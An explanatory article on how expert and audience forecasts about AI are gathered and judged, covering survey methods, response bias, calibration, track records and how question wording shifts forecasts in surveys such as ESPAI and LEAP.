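# Expert and audience forecasts about AI and other technologies: how consensus is measured and how it compares with scored track records

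## What a poll, a consensus forecast and a track record are

Technology forecasting means predicting whether, when or how far a technology will develop. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from groups, including surveyed researchers, standing expert panels, users of prediction websites, newsletter readers and samples of the general public. Most people see the result as a single year or percentage that "experts expect". How reliable that figure is depends on the question the group answered and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

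In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers, all with papers at leading conferences, when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic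 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September.

The researchers may well have been badly wrong, but the 28-year gap between the two dates doesn't establish that. A median year is the middle of a spread, so a median of 2054 can still leave some probability for 2026. This is also one question out of many, and it attracts attention because the event has happened, while milestones that researchers expected by 2026 and that haven't arrived are rarely written about.

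Reports about AI tend to confuse opinion polls, elicited forecasts and track records. In an opinion poll, people agree or disagree with a statement. In an elicited forecast, they give a probability, a date or a quantity. A track record is a set of dated forecasts by the same person, group or method, all scored against what happened, including the forecasts that were wrong.

### An opinion poll: the AAAI survey of 2025

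The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment; about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). The survey asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the same figure.

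The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer on. Only slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% amounts to about 200 researchers.

The larger problem is that almost nothing could show the 76% to be right or wrong. Suppose that in 2031 a laboratory builds a system that everyone agrees is AGI. The laboratory will have scaled something up, but it will also have added methods that nobody used in early 2025, so whether the system counts as "current approaches" will be a matter of judgment. The survey item also gave no date, so the doubters could not be proved right by AGI failing to arrive in time. "Unlikely" was not tied to a probability, and one respondent may have meant 5% and another 40%. The Decoder also notes that the field has no agreed test for AGI.

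Other items in the same survey asked for different kinds of statement. According to AAAI, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is holding research back, which is a judgement about the present. The Decoder reports that 82% want public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which is a preference. When asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% said at least half. This answer is numerical but is not a forecast, because it is hard to think of an observation that would settle who was right.

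News reports can also overstate such answers. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that, according to hundreds of researchers, the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. The respondents had said that one route was unlikely to lead to AGI, which is a weaker claim.

Polls are still useful as evidence about what the people who answer them believe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method of its researcher surveys notes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. The answers showed that assumption to be false, whether or not the worry is sound. The AAAI figure is likewise evidence of what some members of a research community believed in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI itself.

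### Probabilities, dates and curves

Elicitation is the procedure for turning a person's belief into a recorded answer. The simplest elicited forecast is a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. For example, clearthis and Caracoa posted the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and answer forecasting questions. The median answer from 73 forecasters was a 1% chance that this would happen before July 2025. A person who answers 1% expects that about one in 100 of the events they give that probability will happen.

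AI had produced no such proof by July 2025, which fits a forecast of 1% only slightly better than a forecast of 10%. The first forecaster had given 99% to this outcome and the second 90%, so it favours the first by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. If AI had solved a problem in time, the result would have favoured the second by a factor of ten. One expected result is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, and telling forecasters apart takes many questions or a surprising result.

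Questions about timing need more than one probability. The December 2024 survey was the fourth round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts had also run in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Each respondent who got a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A respondent might say that there is a 10% chance of a milestone within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 60.

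Those three points lie on a cumulative curve. Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. F starts at or near zero and can only stay level or rise, since anything that has happened within 10 years has also happened within 20. To fill in the years between the three points, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves with two adjustable parameters. Several quantities then come straight off the curve:

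- The median is the time at which F reaches 50%, here 20 years. The respondent thinks the milestone as likely to come before that as after it (or never).
- The lower and upper quartiles are the times at which F reaches 25% and 75%. The respondent gives an even chance to the span between them.
- The probability of any interval is a difference. In the example, arrival between year 5 and year 20 has a probability of 50% − 10% = 40%.

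A real curve on the mathematical question shows how wide these spreads can be. At one point, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a combined median of December 2035, a lower quartile before 2030 and an upper quartile of August 2045. They gave 26.5% to a date before 2030 and 7.3% to one after January 2070. The median alone would hide that they thought the 2020s quite possible. Similarly, the median of 2054 is not enough to judge the researchers of December 2024 fairly, because it does not show the height of their curve at 2026.

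### One figure for many people

The word "median" can mean the middle of one person's curve or the middle answer in a group, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Suppose five researchers' own median years are 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2100. The median across the group is 2045 and the mean is 2056. Either could serve as the consensus forecast, meaning a single figure or curve that summarises the group's answers. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the respondents' whole curves and took the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. By that method, the 2023 respondents put solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics 27 years away, further off than any of the other 38 tasks in the survey.

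People can disagree widely and still produce a consensus forecast in this sense. The forecasts of the five researchers above span 70 years, and only one of the five holds the median view. A larger sample makes the estimate of the average opinion more precise without bringing the opinions closer together. ESPAI's 2023 results had a narrower confidence band than its 2022 results, and Grace and colleagues warn that the reason is the larger number of respondents.

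Disagreement between forecasters is separate from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and a panel can have plenty of both. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of experts repeatedly since 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement and individual uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This looks far more confident than ESPAI's forecast of 2054, at least partly because the LEAP question also counts substantial help, which is easier to give than a solution.

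Small differences of this kind decide how a forecast resolves, that is, how a known outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance. The proofs of autumn 2026 bear quite differently on five forecasts about nearly the same thing:

| Forecast | Question | Answer | After the proofs of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2024, in Todd | When will AI solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem? | Median about 2054 | Happened; the score depends on the probability given to 2026 |
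| clearthis and Caracoa | Will AI solve one before July 2025? | 1% | No |
| Metaculus | When will AI, operating independently, solve one and have the proof in a peer-reviewed journal? | Median December 2035 | Needs a journal publication |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Will AI solve one, or substantially help, by 2040? | 60% | Yes |
| Todd, own forecast | Will AI do so by December 2027? | 7% | Yes |

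The Riemann proof does not by itself settle the third question, because Alpöge worked alongside Claude and released code rather than a journal article. The LEAP question resolves as a yes, but it would also have done so if the result had come in 2039. We therefore can't tell from the panel's 60% figure whether it expected the result as early as 2026.

### Track records and calibration

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, calls the 7% "woefully off". It was a poor forecast of that event, but events with a 7% probability should happen about once in 14 times. If they never happened, the forecaster would be setting such probabilities too high. Telling whether this miss was bad luck or bad judgement requires looking at the rest of the forecaster's answers.

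A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 50 different events, about 35 of them should happen. If only 20 do, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, which is called discrimination. Scoring formulas reward both calibration and discrimination.

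The same idea works for dates. If the curves for 40 milestones are well calibrated, about 10 milestones should arrive before their lower quartile, 20 between the quartiles and 10 after the upper one. Counting only the milestones that have arrived by 2026 would make almost any long-range forecast look too slow, because the count leaves out those that will arrive later. Judging the forecasts by one spectacular proof has the same problem. A fair test uses the probability that forecasters gave each milestone of arriving by 2026 and scores all of the milestones, including those that have not arrived.

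In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who correctly predicted the advance in mathematics. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Someone who has heard only of this success can't tell how far to trust Schmidt's next prediction, because that depends on all the others he has made.

Superforecasters are people whom organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast many of the same questions, including some on AI, and tried to persuade one another. AI researchers usually know the subject but have no comparable forecasting record. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it,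 who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Agreement as evidence

There is a respectable argument that agreement among informed people should often be a good guide to what will happen. If each person has some evidence that the others lack, and their mistakes point in different directions, a summary of their answers can be more accurate than most of the individual answers. The argument fails to the extent that they have read the same papers and share a false assumption. A thousand answers may then carry little more information than a few dozen, even though the agreement looks as impressive as it would if the answers were independent.

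A similar dispute arises over agreement between methods. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They treat these methods as independent and the shared shift as strengthening the evidence. That independence seems doubtful, because survey respondents can read the markets, traders can read the surveys, and all of them saw the same AI systems come out. Some of the shift is probably a response to real progress, which is some evidence, and some may be people following each other.

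A consensus forecast that stays steady is no better evidence of settled knowledge than one that moves. ESPAI collects forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, going from 2061 to 2060. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, it was 2047, a shift of 13 years in a single year.

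Nobody can yet tell which of those dates was more accurate, and the same is true of most forecasts that people care about. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. But the same kinds of people have also answered a growing number of shorter-range questions, on benchmarks, revenue and particular tasks, whose outcomes are now known.

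## Who is asked and who answers

A survey's population is the group of people whose views the organisers want to know. They can seldom reach everyone in it, so they draw up a sampling frame, a list of people they could invite. Some of those people never receive the invitation, most ignore it, and a few start the survey but don't finish. If the people who answer think differently from the rest of the population, the result will be biased, however many responses there are.

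### From a list of authors to a set of answers

The frame for ESPAI is a list of published authors. In 2022 Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. They wrote to a random half of them, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. They got 738 responses, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address they could find. Their paper and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) give the numbers at each step:

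| Step in 2023 | People |
| --- | --- |
| Authors on the list | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Address worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The response rate was 15% (2,778 of 18,459). The survey excluded people who work on AI but hadn't published at one of the six venues in 2022, such as engineers at companies that keep their research private.

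The organisers first offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. Payment and reminders matter because they bring in people who have no particular interest in the topic.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, which took a median of about 16 minutes. Questions were assigned at random, as was which of two wordings a respondent saw, so 1,714 people answered on HLMI, 774 on the full automation of labour, and about 250 on each of the 39 tasks. Because of the random assignment, the people who estimated a given task should resemble the other respondents, but the margin of error is about 3.3 times as wide as it would be if all 2,778 had answered.

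Grace and colleagues then discarded roughly 1,350 of the 17,793 answers about milestones. Some were incomplete or non-numerical, and 206 people gave probabilities that went down over time, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities.

### The charge of self-selection

Critics of ESPAI usually say that people who worry about AI are more eager to answer a survey about it, which makes its figures on human extinction too high. Critics have also said that many respondents skipped the extinction questions or quit when they reached them. In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts replies that these critics mistook random assignment for skipping. Only about a quarter of respondents were randomly assigned the version about extinction within 100 years, but nearly all the others got one of two similar versions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the 2023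 survey finished it. The reply is convincing for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

That leaves the 85% who never answered anything. The size of the error they can cause follows from a simple formula:

bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Here r is the response rate, R is the average answer among respondents and N is the average among non-respondents. With r at 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups would bias the survey's average by 8.5 points. AI Impacts points out that 15% is respectable for a survey of this size, and that a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. A higher rate leaves less room for bias, but at either rate the size of the bias depends almost entirely on R − N, which nobody can observe directly.

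Grace and colleagues compared responders with non-responders by looking up public information on random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People working in industry were 61% as common among the responders as among the non-responders, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant association with people's forecasts. The main exception was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have moved the forecast earlier. The share giving at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI was 57.8% among all respondents, 56.3% among those with over 10,000 citations, and 48.0% among those with 20 or more years in their field.

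This comparison can't detect a difference of opinion between two people of the same sex, region and seniority, so AI Impacts adds other evidence. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group, so the worried enthusiasts can't account for that figure.

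This handles worried people who are eager to answer better than dismissive people who refuse. AI Impacts acknowledges that some researchers decline because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, but AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely and would have little effect. If those 10% would all have answered close to zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes drops from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median stays at 5% or above. If they made up 16% of non-respondents, the share would fall just below half and the median would fall below 5%. The exact figure is therefore somewhat sensitive to these refusals, but the finding that a large share of AI researchers take the risk seriously would hold even if many more had refused.

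### Asking the same people again

LEAP uses several frames, because the Forecasting Research Institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew computer scientists from lists of highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers, and economists mostly from the literature on technology and growth. Industry staff came from the developers of leading models and from well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers from think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives these counts, from which the shares follow:

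| Group | On the full list | Took part | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

That makes 280 people, but the reported panel has 339 experts, all of whom completed at least one of the first three surveys. The difference presumably comes from other routes onto the panel, such as recommendations by invited experts. By current job, the 339 are 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The study also includes 60 superforecasters, out of 67 invited, and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had been diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies.

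An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000 and can win extra prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, far longer than the typical ESPAI respondent did. But a monthly commitment deters more people than a single questionnaire does, and it deters some more than others. Of the people invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that overlaps with work on AI risk. Among respondents, the share was 28%. The share who worked at the top AI labs fell from 18% of invitees to 8% of respondents.

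The researchers corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented ones until the sample matches the invited list on several traits. After raking, lab employees made up 16% of the weighted sample and people with ties to effective altruism 12%. The headline results hardly changed, which suggests that imbalances in those traits had little effect. But raking assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't.

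LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. ESPAI drew a largely new set of respondents each time, so a shift in its forecast could come from people changing their minds or from different people answering. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues don't explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as the full sample. But such data can't show which people changed their forecasts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a 2019 survey as the first on AI progress to recontact earlier respondents, in this case from ESPAI's 2016 round. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a repeated panel may also help identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

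In spring 2026, LEAP again asked its panel one of its first questions, about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, their individual changes could also be measured, which would not have been possible with two separate samples. 15% of participants went up by more than a full level and 11% went down by more than one.

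Drop-out can undo much of this benefit. Suppose 60 panel members give an event a 20% chance and 40 give it 50%, so the average is 32%. If half of the first group leave, the average of the remaining 70 is 37%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times removes the false rise, since those 70 also averaged 37% at the start. But the result then describes only the people who stayed, who may have followed AI more closely than those who left.

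LEAP lost people unevenly across its three groups. *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, roughly 82%, 97% and 73% of those in each group who took part in any of the first three waves. The panel is still running, and its tenth wave went out in June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Drop-out will matter even more for questions that the panel itself settles. One question is when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the outcome will depend partly on who is still a panellist by then.

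### Polls of audiences

Many polls about AI have no sampling frame. A newsletter writer puts a link at the bottom of an issue, someone with a large following posts a poll on X, or a speaker asks a room for a show of hands. A website can also open a forecasting survey to anyone who finds it, as AI Digest has done. These polls are cheap and fast, and the organiser can ask respondents for probabilities.

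Audience polls usually have no response rate because nobody knows how many people had the chance to answer. A newsletter writer knows the number of subscribers, but not how many of them saw the link or how many non-subscribers got it from a friend. On X, people who don't follow the author can see the poll through reposts, and the view counter counts views rather than people. In a lecture hall, someone could count the audience, but a person who doesn't raise a hand might mean "no", be unsure or not have been listening, and everyone can see how their neighbours respond.

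A conference organiser has the advantage of a list of attendees to write to, but those attendees are already a selected group. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people from conferences on AGI, 60% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% among members of a Greek AI society and 50% among highly cited AI authors. The median for all respondents was 75%, which is higher than in three of the four groups and depends on how many people from each group answered.

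A large sample doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to answer a poll. In an invented example, a newsletter has 20,000 readers, 30% of whom believe that AI will transform the economy by 2035. The believers find the poll exciting, and 20% of them answer it, which gives 1,200 responses. Only 5% of the other 14,000 readers answer, which gives 700. Believers therefore make up 63% of the 1,900 respondents, more than double their share of the readership.

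If the newsletter grew to 200,000 readers with the same habits, the poll would get 19,000 votes and still report 63%. The conventional margin of error would shrink from about 2 points to 0.7, making the wrong answer look more reliable. The extra votes don't help because the number of respondents doesn't appear in the formula above. A random sample of 100 readers, all of whom replied, would probably give a result between 21% and 39%. The writer can't correct the poll by reweighting without knowing how much more often believers click. Even a perfect poll of these readers would describe only people who subscribe to a newsletter about AI.

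### What the respondents are experts in

ESPAI's respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and only 7.6% of those in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Grace and colleagues rightly cite this figure as a sign that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, but it also means that more than nine in ten respondents hadn't studied the question closely. A sample with more people who had studied it would be more open to the charge of self-selection.

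Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record in forecasting but usually no background in AI. On the LEAP forecasts that bear on the speed of AI progress, they were statistically indistinguishable from experts 69% of the time and predicted slower progress than experts 26% of the time. Some gaps were large. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

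Employees of AI companies may know what is coming, but they also have money or reputation at stake. LEAP has found little sign that they are more bullish than academics, or that economists are more sceptical than either. The researchers compared every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagree a lot, but their field of work doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement.

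This evidence is limited because each group is small, so moderate differences could easily go undetected. The industry group is also broad, and only 20 of its 76 respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panel members skip certain questions because they have inside information, which removes some of the best-informed answers. The median LEAP expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading labs have predicted, and 20 people are too few to show whether the staff of those companies agree with their bosses.

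## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

Two versions of a question can mean the same thing and still get very different forecasts from the same population. To measure this, researchers run a randomised experiment in which each half of the sample sees a different version. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should hold similar beliefs, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The result is easiest to interpret when the versions are logically equivalent, since nobody with a consistent view then has a reason to answer them differently.

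### Asking for a probability or for a year

ESPAI included an experiment on question wording in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. Half of the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated how likely the milestone was by each (the fixed-years wording). The other half saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to reach each (the fixed-probabilities wording). Grace and colleagues kept every respondent on one wording throughout to minimise confusion, so no respondent could notice a conflict between their answers to the two wordings.

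Suppose that a researcher, Ana, has one consistent view about when HLMI will arrive. Under the fixed-years wording, she gives the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and answers 10%, 30% and 65%. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, she gives the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and answers 10, 35 and 120 years. All her answers lie on the same cumulative probability curve, so an analyst would draw the same forecast from either set, apart from small errors in fitting a smooth curve to three points.

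*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that in 2016, people asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years. People who were instead asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, though consistent answers would have given 50%.

Those two medians should match if people answer consistently. If the median date for a 50% chance is 40 years away, half of that group would give at least a 50% chance within 40 years, and the other half would give at most 50%. The median answer to the other question should therefore also be about 50%. Random differences between the two groups could explain a small gap, but are unlikely to explain one that recurs in the same direction.

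In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away (2057). The published figure of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts still moved earlier, though, because even the fixed-years figure for 2023 was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years wording also produced systematically later dates in 2022.

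Wording also affects forecasts about things other than HLMI, and forecasts by people who aren't AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the original report on the 2016 survey, found an effect of wording in every prediction question and in pilot studies. Grace adds that the fixed-years wording gave later dates for most of the individual tasks and occupations, and mostly did the same in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small jobs for pay.

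Curve-fitting could exaggerate the effect, because the two wordings produce different points from which to estimate the rest of the curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this step involves judgement. But the 2016 comparison of 50% with 30% uses the raw answers, so curve-fitting can't explain the whole effect.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

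ESPAI also asks about the end point of automation in two ways. The HLMI question is about every task. The other is about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, ESPAI tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

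An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace goes further and says that FAOL logically has to come before HLMI. The forecasts in all three surveys have it the other way round, by a wide margin:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
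| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the AI commentator thezvi wrote that the contrast between the 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) "makes no sense", and regarded the 2047 date for HLMI as late but reasonable. The gap is much smaller at the 10% level. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and the same chance of FAOL by 2037.

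The raw medians from 2016 show both wording effects together. Respondents who got the FAOL question had first answered questions about particular jobs:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL, after questions on particular jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |
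| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |

At 20 years the probability falls from 10% to 0.01%, a factor of a thousand. That ratio is a bit misleading, because people don't distinguish carefully between tiny probabilities, and an answer of 0.1% would have cut the factor to a hundred. The 50% date, which moved from 40 years to 90, is a more measured comparison. Still, a government planning for the next 20 years would treat a 10% chance very differently from a chance near zero.

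Asking different experts changed the forecast much less than this change of question did. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked people in AI and robotics about HLMI in almost identical words. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the roboticists and 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI. Forecasts did differ widely by where respondents took their first degree, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who studied in Asia and 74 years for those who studied in North America.

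### Possible explanations

Nobody has a well-tested explanation for either effect. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The two questions differ in at least three ways, any of which might matter: FAOL refers to occupations rather than tasks, different questions came before each, and only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

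The missing instruction can't explain much of the gap. If tasks and occupations amount to the same thing, and d is the chance of a major disruption within 20 years, the overall chance of automation would still be (1 − d) × 10% even if a disruption ruled out automation. To bring that down to 0.01%, d would have to be 99.9%. In the answers given as dates, HLMI had a 50% chance at 40 years and FAOL didn't reach 10% until 50 years, so respondents would have had to put the chance of a disruption within 40 years above 80%. It's hard to believe that the typical AI researcher thought disruption was that likely.

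A more serious possibility is that respondents interpret "task" and "occupation" differently. They may think of a "task" as something short and separate, like translating a page, while an "occupation" also involves deciding what needs doing and answering for the result. They may also think of employers, unions and regulators when they read about occupations, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in a careful review of the field, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If reviewers can read the question that way, some respondents in the middle of a long survey probably did too.

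In the 2016 survey, the gap appeared even when the question was about a single job, AI researcher. Respondents with a first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 109 years, while others in that group expected HLMI, which covers every task an AI researcher does, in 30. For North America the figures were 124 and 74 years. This suggests that FAOL's later date isn't due only to the wait for the last of thousands of jobs to be automated. The Asian group's date for AI researchers was even five years later than its 104-year date for all occupations, which is impossible if AI research is one of them. Curve-fitting or skipped answers might explain those five years, but they don't explain the 79 years between the group's dates for HLMI and AI researchers.

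Respondents to the same survey didn't give late dates for every job. They put truck driving 10 to 13 years away and retail sales 10 to 20 years away, depending on region. The word "occupation" alone doesn't seem to make respondents place every job in the next century.

The remaining possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too. Full automation can't come before the hardest job is automated, so someone who has just put that job 80 years away has to put FAOL at least as far off. HLMI respondents weren't prompted to think about the hardest job and may have pictured typical tasks, most of which looked fairly easy to automate.

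Such an order effect wouldn't show which group reasoned better. The HLMI respondents may have forgotten the hard cases, or the others may have given the difficulties too much weight after several questions about surgeons and AI researchers. A survey could separate the effects of question order and wording by randomly assigning respondents to four groups: HLMI asked directly, HLMI asked after the questions about jobs, FAOL asked directly, and FAOL asked after those questions. If the job questions are responsible, both groups that saw them first should give later dates, whereas if the word "occupation" is responsible, both FAOL groups should give later dates.

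None of this explains why asking about fixed years gives later dates than asking about fixed probabilities, since that effect appears within both the HLMI and FAOL questions. The survey questions were phrased in years from now, so it shouldn't matter if people forget what year it is and round it down to 2000 or 2010, which a reader of Grace's post suggested as an explanation.

The fixed-years wording gave a later forecast even for full automation (FAOL in the table), the most distant event in the survey. Under that wording, it had a 3% chance within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 50 years. These answers don't fit one possible explanation, that people simply spread their probabilities over whatever dates they see, giving a low number to the first, a middling one to the second and a high one to the last. That habit would make distant events look too near,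 as well as making nearby ones look too distant.

A better possible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities wording assumes the milestone will happen. A sceptic can easily answer a fixed-years question with 0% or 2%. Asked for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, the same person has to name a date for something they may not expect at all, and may name one that is too early. But this effect should be strongest at 90%, and the wordings already disagree at 10%, which came at 15 years under one wording and 20 under the other.

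Many respondents may have had no settled forecast to report, and this could underlie all of these explanations. Few had thought much about when HLMI might arrive, and someone without a ready answer has to build one from whatever is at hand, including the words and numbers in the question. Grace also found that more than half of the 2016 respondents believed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, although the answers varied enormously. Many of them had probably not compared their views with those of colleagues.

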